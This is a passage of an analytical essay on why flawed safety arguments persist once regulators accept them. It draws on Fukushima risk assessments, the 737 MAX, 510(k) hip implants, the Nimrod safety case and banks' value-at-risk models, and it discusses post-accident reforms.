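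The NRC accepted the study too early. It promoted precise comparisons with other risks before independent experts had properly checked the calculations, and the reviewers later found that some people had used the figures "prematurely". There was no long record of reactor accidents to check the results against, so only a careful review could have justified confidence in them.

Discarding WASH-1400's method along with its headline figure would also have been a mistake, because the NRC would have lost its best guide to which accidents deserved attention. The NRC's partial withdrawal of its endorsement can't explain Three Mile Island, because the neglect of small leaks began earlier. After the accident, the NRC expanded its research on human error, fires and earthquakes. In 1990 it published new assessments of five plants, which used fifteen more years of data and gave similar results with somewhat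 lower risks.

WASH-1400 also identified station blackout as important, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. Japanese advisers still called such a blackout improbable in 1993. A risk assessment can therefore help find weak points even when its total accident rate should not be trusted.

### Comparing calculated and observed core damage

Regulators compare a reactor's total calculated core damage frequency with numerical criteria. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) report in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that calculated frequencies for light-water reactors, the most common type, usually lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with values near 10⁻⁶ for some new or upgraded plants.

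By 2012 the world's nuclear plants had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation. A rate of 10⁻⁴ core damage events per reactor-year would give about one event in that time. Sornette and colleagues counted three to five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Adding about 400 reactor-years for each year since then brings the total to between 16,000 and 21,000. The calculations below use a round 20,000, which gives two expected events at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

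| Accidents counted | Core damage events | Reactor-years per event | Compared with 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, Fukushima as one event | 3 | 6,700 | 1.5 times as often |
| All three, Fukushima as three events | 5 | 4,000 | 2.5 times as often |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as one event | 2 | 10,000 | The same |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima as three events | 4 | 5,000 | Twice as often |

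Fukushima can reasonably be counted as three accidents or as one, depending on the purpose. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, and three reactors melted down, so an estimate of the average rate should count three. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they provide only about as much statistical evidence as one accident.

Three independent accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of at least three accidents in that time would be 32%, compared with about 0.1% at 10⁻⁵. The record is therefore consistent with the highest calculated values and hard to reconcile with a worldwide average near the lowest.

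The gap between calculated and actual rates is wider for large releases of radioactive material. Their calculated frequencies were typically a tenth of those for core damage, and even a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year implies only 0.2 such releases in 20,000 reactor-years. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or four if each Fukushima reactor is counted separately.

Other published estimates of the accident rate are higher. Downer cites Ramana's estimate of one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, and a range from Taebi and colleagues of one every 1,300 to 3,600. These estimates date from 2011 and 2012, when reactors had accumulated less operating time, and they also depend on what counts as an accident.

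Because there have been few meltdowns, Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. They found that the chance of a loss of at least S was proportional to S^(−0.7), so a loss ten times as large was still about a fifth as likely. The frequencies that analysts had calculated fell much more steeply as losses grew, and were about a hundred times too low for losses above a billion dollars.

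That comparison is limited because the risk curves dated mainly from the 1970s and the incidents came from many kinds of nuclear facility. It is therefore stronger evidence that the early studies underestimated very costly accidents than that a modern assessment of a particular reactor is wrong by the same factor.

#### Whether old accidents say anything about new reactors

Operators change their plants after every major accident. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, acknowledges that, as a result, each new accident supposedly happens at a plant that differs from the last one. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design very unlike a Western light-water reactor, and Fukushima Daiichi was old and stood on an exposed coast.

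The data partly support this objection. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but they found no significant change in the proportion that became very costly. This suggests the industry had become better at preventing incidents than at limiting them.

Downer adds that if meltdowns at older plants are irrelevant to a new design, so are the thousands of reactor-years that older plants ran without one. The designer of a new reactor can reject the historical rate as a forecast, but then has only the calculation to rely on.

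Specialists also object that risk assessments are for comparing designs and finding weaknesses, and that nobody should read the totals as forecasts. That use is reasonable and close to what the NRC told its staff in 1979. But it does not justify an operator offering a core damage frequency as proof that a plant meets a limit of 10⁻⁴.

An average rate also can't show which assessments are wrong. If 95% of reactors had a true core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ and the other 5% had a frequency of 3 × 10⁻³, the average would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, close to the observed rate. The same average could come from every reactor being slightly more dangerous than calculated. Fukushima resembles the first case, because TEPCO left out a large hazard at that site.

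### Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for such errors in advance. They add the risk from the case in which the argument is unsound:

P = P(sound) × p + P(unsound) × q.

Here p is the calculated probability and q is the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. When p is very small, nearly all of P can come from the second term, as in the earlier example of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

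In November 2010 TEPCO gave the core damage frequency of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 as 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 1% chance that the analysts had omitted a hazard that would damage the core once in a thousand years. The corrected frequency is

0.99 × 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or about 257 times the published figure.

| Chance of an omitted hazard of 10⁻³ per year | Corrected frequency per year | Multiple of TEPCO's figure |
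|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27 |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 257 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 2,600 |

The 1% case would still have met the usual limit of 10⁻⁴, so the correction alone would not have been grounds to reject the plant. But to trust TEPCO's published figure, the reviewer had to believe that the chance of such an omission was below one in 26,000, because otherwise the omitted hazard would add at least as much risk as the figure itself.

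For Unit 1, even a 1% chance that the analysis had omitted something was too low, because TEPCO's analysts knew they had left out tsunamis and earthquakes. Only the frequency of those hazards was uncertain.

#### Are the added numbers just guesses?

An operator might fairly complain that the reviewer has replaced a detailed calculation with two invented numbers. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values for P(unsound) and q are rarely available, and that q is usually harder to estimate.

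One suggested way to estimate the chance of a serious flaw in a reactor assessment is to look at how often similar work contains errors. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Both figures make a one-in-26,000 chance of a serious flaw look implausibly small, although neither measures errors in reactor assessments.

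"Probing the Improbable" separates three ways in which an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. At Fukushima, the main fault was in the model. Reviewers can use this division to check an argument, but not to work out how probable each kind of failure is.

A flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is high. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than the physicists had assumed, because nobody could observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹²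 per year.

Still, leaving out the correction means assuming that P(unsound) × q is zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, points out that engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Someone had to decide whether to launch, and the only probabilities available were experts' rough estimates.

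For Fukushima, the IAEA's inference from the 1991 leak supports a q of about 10⁻³ per year. No comparable evidence supported the value of P(unsound), so an operator under pressure could choose one small enough to pass. The correction is therefore more useful for showing how much confidence an argument needs than for producing a new official number.

A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it does not depend on the first. But two tsunami studies that use the same historical earthquake catalogue can easily be wrong for the same reason.

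### Why aircraft estimates may deserve more trust

Downer argues that safety estimates for jetliners have generally proved accurate because they depend less on calculation than they appear to on paper. He says that in practice the FAA relies on how earlier aircraft performed and asks whether the changes in a new design are likely to make that performance worse.

This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly, so the long service record of earlier aircraft remains relevant. Manufacturers expected electronic flight controls and composite materials to save a lot of weight, but waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. The industry also investigates its failures in unusual detail. After two De Havilland Comets crashed in the 1950s, investigators found cracks that pressure tests had missed, starting at the corners of the square windows. Airliners have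 had rounded windows ever since.

Reactor designers have much less operating experience to draw on than aircraft designers. Reactors come in several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each plant to local conditions such as flood and earthquake risks. Even if the world's reactors had run for 20,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, the rule of three would support only a claim that the average rate was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models instead of estimating it largely from operating records, as aviation regulators can.

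The 737 MAX seems to be a counterexample to the idea that long experience and cautious change make a safety assessment trustworthy. It belonged to one of the most familiar aircraft families in the world and was similar to earlier 737s, yet two of them crashed in less than five months.

But MCAS had no service record on the 737. Decades of safe flights by earlier models provided good evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but almost none about how crews would cope with MCAS after a sensor failure. In this respect, the crashes illustrate Downer's argument, which predates them.

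The error also became clear quickly in service, but only after two crashes. If 400 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for two years, they would log 2.4 million hours. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the chance of two crashes caused by failures of the same function would be about three in a million. A reactor operator could wait centuries for equally clear evidence that an estimate was wrong.

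The MAX exposes a weakness in Downer's account as a guide for regulators. If people decide that a design was too novel only after it crashes, no accident could count against the theory. Regulators need to recognise a risky change beforehand, but Downer concedes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can never perfectly define what counts as a "light modification". That judgement depends partly on the manufacturer's willingness to accept costly caution.

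The same essay attributes the MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings". Downer distinguishes such failures from accidents caused by reasonable beliefs that no practicable test would have corrected. Boeing could have tested its assumptions about pilots more realistically, so the crashes are weak evidence about the limits of what engineers can know. They do show that an aircraft family's long history can make a regulator too confident about a new function, and that regulators should rely on a service record only for the parts and conditions it covers.

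## How acceptance keeps a flawed argument in place

In 2002 TEPCO stopped relying on the tsunami height in Fukushima Daiichi's licence, and in 2008 it calculated that a large wave could flood part of the site, but the licence stayed the same. This is an example of entrenchment, the tendency of an accepted argument to stay in force after evidence against it has appeared. It can happen in at least six ways, most of which come from practices that regulators have good reasons to keep.

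### The accepted figure becomes the legal baseline

When a regulator writes an estimate into a licence, the estimate becomes a legal requirement. The operator then complies by meeting that figure, even if nobody still believes it is accurate.

In March 2011, Fukushima Daiichi was still licensed on the basis of a 3.122 m tsunami, although TEPCO had voluntarily raised its pumps. The regulator, NISA, reportedly had no legal power to make existing plants meet new standards (backfitting), so an official who thought the licensed height was too low could only try to persuade the company. Japan introduced compulsory backfitting after the accident.

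Inspections do not help correct a flawed safety case if inspectors check only that the operator complies with it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a British judge's speech to nuclear engineers, recalls evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails, perhaps because they thought their job was to check that the operator was following its accepted safety case. They seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

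With a fixed figure, the operator knows what to build, and inspectors can apply the same test every year. It also stops an operator from weakening its defences whenever a new study gives a lower estimate. TEPCO was free to build above the minimum in its licence. The problem was that NISA had no way to raise that minimum.

### New evidence has to meet a higher standard

An applicant for a licence has to show that a plant is safe, but once the plant is running, the burden of proof usually shifts to anyone who wants to change it.

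Suppose a plant would suffer core damage on average once in a thousand years if a disputed theory about earthquakes is right, and has no other significant risk. An applicant who must keep the expected frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per year has to show that the theory has less than a 10% chance of being right. A critic of a licensed plant who must prove the theory more likely than not has to show that the chance is above 50%. If the evidence puts the chance between 10% and 50%, the regulator would refuse a new plant but leave an identical old one running.

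TEPCO's managers sent the 2008 tsunami result to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for study, so the new estimate would not be used until experts agreed that a great earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The old estimate had been accepted without anyone showing that such an earthquake could not happen there.

Similarly, the 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash. According to the House committee, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency did not ground the plane until after the second crash.

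It was reasonable for TEPCO to ask the engineering society, because the trial calculation used a fault from another part of the trench, and rebuilding plants after every such calculation would sometimes waste a lot of money. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors while the experts deliberated, and it would have lost only the cost of the doors if the experts had then rejected the theory.

### Precedent takes the place of evidence

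In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often avoid clinical trials by using the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains how some high-risk implants came to use this route. When Congress set up device regulation in 1976, it wanted the riskiest devices to go through full premarket approval, with clinical data. As a compromise, it let some types already on sale take the easier route. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set a timetable for ending this exception, but the agency had still not finished in December 2012.

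The ASR XL was an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared it in 2008 through the 510(k) route, which relies on a device's similarity to earlier devices, called predicates. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its ancestry through 95 devices. Each of the main features that DePuy relied on resembled a feature of some predicate, but no earlier hip had combined them. The ancestry went back to three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients so often needed a revision, a second operation to replace the implant.

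The head of the FDA's device centre said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered that older device off the market. The makers had withdrawn the old hips themselves, so the hips still counted as predicates.

Risk can build up along a chain of predicates even when each one is good. If each new device is 5% riskier than the last, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice, the risk doubles after about 14 generations. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, points out that equivalence shows only that a device is no worse than its predicate, so a flaw in the predicate can pass to its successors. It cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a predicate that has been recalled.

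DePuy also sold a resurfacing version of the ASR, which removes less of the thigh bone. About 93,000 patients worldwide received one of the two versions between July 2003 and August 2010, when DePuy recalled both (*Living with a recalled implant*). *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) reports that 7.5% of the ASR resurfacing hips in the registry for England and Wales needed revision within three years. The British benchmark is 10% in ten years, which people usually read as 1% a year. In Australia's registry, 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed revision within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips (*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*).

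These registry figures are only indirect evidence about the ASR XL, which had a conventional stem. But the Australian registry first reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the XL. The FDA did not order manufacturers to study metal-on-metal hips already in patients until May 2011, nine months after the recall, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

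A hip implant is much easier to test than a reactor. A trial with about 380 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of distinguishing a three-year revision rate of 7.5% from one of 3%. Regulators had therefore accepted precedent in place of evidence that DePuy could have collected.

Surgical meshes are another example. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's website had no safety information on them. Six others lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and contained no clinical data.

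It is harder to show that the 510(k) route makes devices in general less safe. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but that devices with full premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled over a given period. Neither figure shows whether the route itself makes devices less safe, because most devices take it and the FDA reserves full approval mainly for riskier ones.

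A new trial of a slightly altered bandage or scalpel would cost a lot and reveal very little. The FDA's 510(k) rules instead allowed clearance based on similarity to an earlier device. Of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared this way from 2008 to 2023, manufacturers recalled 6.2%, and only 0.3% were in the most serious class of recall (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*). Aviation regulators likewise let a manufacturer certify a changed airliner partly on the basis of its predecessor. Precedent is good evidence when the predecessor has a good record and the changes leave that record relevant, but the 510(k) rules did not require anyone to check the predecessor's record.

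### Analysts assume the conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

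The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption among them that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

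BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that later destroyed Nimrod XV230 was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Nimrod Review describes the rupture as a missed warning.

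Thirty years of service was weaker evidence of safety than the people relying on it thought. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind rules out, with 95% confidence, only a fleet-wide rate above one fire every ten years. The refuelling system that probably caused the overflow had been permanently fitted for only about half that time. The aircraft were also getting older, and the air force was using them more heavily.

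Haddon-Cave later described military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He recommended calling them "risk cases". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had similar concerns and wanted the writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work was needed.

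Analysts do have to start from some expectation, and they would be foolish to ignore decades of service. McDermid and Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case an old aircraft should have had when it was new, and advised concentrating on its present hazards. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", and he concluded in the review that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and saved XV230.

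### Those who benefit build the model

Regulators often rely on risk estimates from the company that gains most from a low one. TEPCO and Boeing, for example, both supplied their own assessments. The effect of this incentive is easier to study in banking, because a bank's risk model produces a prediction every day and the bank learns the next day whether it was right.

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for national regulators, agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The models estimate "value at risk", defined here as the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank with an accurate model should exceed its estimate about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days. These larger losses are called exceptions. The bank's required capital was roughly its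 own risk estimate times a multiplier that rose with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89% | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | 11% | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 4 |

The penalty was too small to remove the advantage of understating risk. Suppose a bank's model gives half the true value at risk. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, the bank will have about 31 exceptions a year and get the highest multiplier, 4. Its capital requirement is then 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the true value at risk, a third less than the 3 times required of a bank with an accurate model. This advantage might not last, because supervisors could demand a better model and were supposed to investigate after ten exceptions.

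The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008. With an accurate model, either count would have been practically impossible.

Those counts do not prove that UBS understated its risk on purpose. Banks based their models on recent market data, and the years before the crisis had been calm. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found the opposite bias at six large Canadian banks, which had two exceptions in 7,354 trading days when 74 were expected. But Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had more exceptions after their capital had fallen, when a low estimate benefited them most. The two studies suggest that self-interest distorts a bank's model mainly when the bank is under pressure.

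Regulators accept company models because the company knows its own system best, and the Nimrod example supports this reasoning. Nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted crews and maintenance staff to have a major role in future safety cases, because they knew how people really used the aircraft and had the strongest personal interest in its safety. A manufacturer's project managers also have inside knowledge, but they have less personal interest in the aircraft's safety because they don't have to fly in it.

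### Defending the method after a failure

A method can survive an accident that discredits an argument based on it. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why people kept trusting reactor risk assessment after the 2011 accident, and identifies four defences of it.

| Defence | How people used it after Fukushima | Downer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment did not really fail | The tsunami exceeded the design basis, so the plant performed as designed | Choosing a realistic design basis is part of the assessment |
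| The failure says little about other plants | The reactors were old, and Japanese regulation was unusually weak | The design was American, 23 US plants still used it, and regulators had repeatedly re-approved it |
| People broke the rules | TEPCO and its regulators behaved badly | People always break some rules, so an assessment should allow for that |
| Experts have fixed the error | Regulators are adding the missing hazards | Nobody can know how many other errors remain |

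Downer accepts that each defence contains some truth, and that scientists should not drop a theory at the first contrary result. For example, an amateur who finds that water boils at 98°C probably has a faulty thermometer. But with all four defences available, no accident could count against the method. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After one of those reactors exploded in 1986, Western experts dismissed the accident as a Soviet problem.

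The claim that TEPCO applied a sound method too narrowly is also a defence of this kind, so it needs checking. Its supporters should be able to say what a correct analysis would have found with the knowledge available before the accident, and for flooding inside the plant they can. They should also look for the same error elsewhere. The American regulator, the NRC, did this after Fukushima and found that its own assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators. Since the mistake also occurred outside Japan, regulators should treat such misapplication as part of the method's normal error rate.

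A promise to fix the error also needs a deadline. In February 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to meet any requirements that came out of its Fukushima review. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licences for that reason.

Downer's strongest point is that nobody can prove that an assessment is complete. This justifies distrusting very low estimates of accident frequency, but it does not show that the error at any particular plant is large.

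### Is acceptance really to blame?

Cost-cutting, a regulator too close to its industry, or honest scientific disagreement could each keep a flawed argument in place on its own. One way to check whether earlier acceptance also mattered is to ask whether the regulator would have accepted the same argument from a new applicant. If so, earlier acceptance is probably not why the argument survived.

The 3.122 m tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi remained in place because it was in the licence. By 2009 TEPCO itself used higher figures, and no side in the scientific dispute was defending the old one.

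The answer is less clear for the 5.7 m estimate. A new plant in 2009 would probably have used the same method, since every Japanese nuclear utility did, and experts sincerely disagreed about earthquakes off Fukushima. TEPCO twice paid to raise its pumps when the accepted method required it, but did not pay to protect the site against a 15.7 m tsunami. That could be because the company used the accepted method to decide what to spend money on, or because raising pumps was much cheaper than protecting the whole site.

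Regulatory capture is another plausible explanation in Japan. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, says that most members of a committee that reviewed the plant's earthquake assessment were academics from a field that the industry heavily funded. A captured regulator would be lenient with new applications as well as old licences, and the record at Fukushima does not clearly separate capture from the effect of earlier acceptance. In another paper on the disaster, Downer warns against inferring deception too quickly, because complex technical claims are often ambiguous.

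The hip implants give the clearest evidence that acceptance matters in its own right. DePuy sold both versions of the ASR in Europe based on their similarity to existing implants. In the United States, the FDA cleared the XL through its chain of predicates but never approved the resurfacing version. The FDA was dealing with the same manufacturer in both decisions, so a general wish to please the company cannot easily explain the difference. The designs differed, which weakens the comparison. But the FDA's head of devices had publicly called for closing the loophole, which an official captured by the industry would have had little reason to do.

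It is harder to attribute what happened after the hips went on sale. DePuy knew about the Australian data from 2007 and at first advised surgeons to change their technique. Britain's regulator did not call for a halt when the 7.5% figure appeared in 2009, and the ASR stayed on sale there until the company withdrew it. Wienroth and colleagues blame a system that put commercial interests ahead of patients. The British Orthopaedic Association says information on failures accumulated slowly, as it always does. Both explanations can be true, and the higher burden of proof for removing a product already in use would have made either problem worse.

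Nimrod is the weakest evidence that acceptance keeps a flawed argument in place. No regulator had accepted an earlier safety case for the aircraft, so the belief that it was safe came from its service record. Haddon-Cave also puts much of the blame on financial pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod. The false confidence existed before the safety case was signed off, though the sign-off gave people a document to cite in support of it.

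### The case for stable rules

If regulators changed the rules after every study, companies could not keep up. Between 2002 and 2009, TEPCO calculated maximum tsunami heights for Fukushima Daiichi of 5.7 m, about 5 m, 15.7 m, 9.2 m and 6.1 m, depending on the earthquake assumed. A company that had to redesign its defences for each new figure, in that order, would have changed its plans four times in seven years, once to a higher wall and three times to a lower one. Such defences take years to design and build, and rushed changes to a reactor can introduce new faults.

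Companies also need some assurance that requirements will stay stable before they invest in a plant that will run for forty years. The NRC's backfitting rule is meant to provide this. In general, the agency may impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it would substantially improve safety and the benefit justifies the cost. But the agency does not have to justify the cost of a change that is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

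Keeping an existing rule during a review is much easier to defend when the review has an end date. Suppose there is an even chance that a new theory is right, and that if it is, the plant will suffer core damage once in a thousand years. The risk of core damage is then about 1 in 670 during a three-year study and about 1 in 100 over twenty years. Temporary protection that removes 90% of the danger would cut those risks to about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 1,000. A regulator can leave the permanent rule alone while experts argue, and still require temporary protection, such as watertight doors, now.

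## What the reforms changed and how Hamaoka's data still passed review

In 2012 the Japanese parliament replaced NISA, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Parliament also empowered the NRA, unlike NISA, to impose new standards on already licensed plants and to shut down those that did not comply. The new standards took effect in July 2013, and operators had to pass a new review before restarting their reactors.

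Missing one of the new deadlines can force a reactor to shut down. Each plant needs a separate backup facility that could keep a reactor under control after a deliberate aircraft crash, and in March 2020 Kyushu Electric shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building one. TEPCO never faced such a deadline for raising the tsunami height in Fukushima Daiichi's licence.

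The NRA can also loosen its requirements. In June 2026 its secretariat proposed starting the grace period for the backup facility when the rest of the plant passes its final check before operation. At the time, the period started earlier, when the NRA approved the plant's detailed design. Under the proposal, a reactor could run for the whole grace period without the backup.

### Adding tsunamis to the risk assessment

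When TEPCO applied in 2013 to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the Sea of Japan, it assessed earthquakes and tsunamis as well as internal events. *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai and colleagues, 2026) gives TEPCO's results for Unit 7. Without the new sea walls, watertight doors and emergency equipment, the estimated frequency of core damage from tsunamis alone was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, twice the usual limit for an existing reactor. With these measures, it fell to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. An assessment limited to internal events would have missed both the tsunami risk and how much the measures reduced it.

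In 2024 TEPCO finished a more detailed model of how water would run across the site and enter through the openings for pipes and cables. The calculated frequency more than doubled, to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, mainly because the reactor building flooded at lower tsunami heights than in the earlier model. Souma and colleagues also found that watertight doors left open by mistake were among the largest contributors to the risk, and they suggest fitting alarms. They see no effective way to prevent core damage once a tsunami exceeds about 17 m.

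These findings are useful because TEPCO can act on them. The total deserves the same caution as TEPCO's older figures. Even a 0.1% chance that the analysis omitted another hazard, one that would damage the core once in a thousand years, would add more than four times that total to the estimated risk.

The NRA does not base its licensing decisions on this total. Operators use the risk assessment to identify the accidents they must prepare for, and they must separately show that the plant can withstand a specified earthquake and tsunami. The specified earthquake and tsunami therefore matter as much as they did before 2011.

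### New rules for assessing aircraft

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not operate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Airlines also had to train pilots in a simulator.

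In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed how Boeing had assessed MCAS. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system can fail. This requirement responds to poor disclosure as well as poor analysis. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

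The Act also restricts delegation, in which a manufacturer's authorised staff make findings of compliance for the FAA. The agency must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new or unusual critical feature before delegating findings on it. Congress also told the FAA to require manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments and to update the assessments after each significant design change. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS would have met neither requirement.

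In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rules for system safety assessments. The regulation now prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, which the FAA had already asked for in its guidance. Manufacturers must also deal with faults that can go unnoticed for several flights and leave an aircraft one further failure away from disaster.

The 2024 rule by itself would probably not have stopped the original MCAS. Its strictest requirements apply to failures the manufacturer ranks as catastrophic, and Boeing had ranked unintended MCAS activation as major. The review of assumptions about pilots is therefore the more important reform for this kind of error. Its value depends on what evidence the FAA accepts as realistic. No known research supported the agency's older assumptions about pilots' reaction times, so somebody has to measure how ordinary crews respond to several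 alarms at once.

### What the FAA approved in 2026

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve a design, and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual aircraft matches that design and is fit to fly. Boeing could have built every early MAX exactly as designed, and each would still have had the dangerous version of MCAS. Approving a design also doesn't prevent bad workmanship. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing's manufacturing came under renewed scrutiny after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in 2024.

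On 20 July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken this authority away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing certificates. After eight months the FAA compared their results, found them similar, and decided that Boeing could do all the work under continued supervision.

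The comparison is reasonable evidence about final inspections, because Boeing finishes many aircraft each month and both groups were doing the same job. However, similar results could also mean that both groups miss the same defects. The comparison is also no evidence about how well Boeing judges the danger of a new design feature, which was the problem with MCAS.

The FAA also approved two new designs. One was the MAX 7, the smallest MAX model, which it certified on 3 August. According to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), the agency first required Boeing to update the flight-control software, improve the cockpit alerts, and redesign the engine anti-ice system so it could not overheat.

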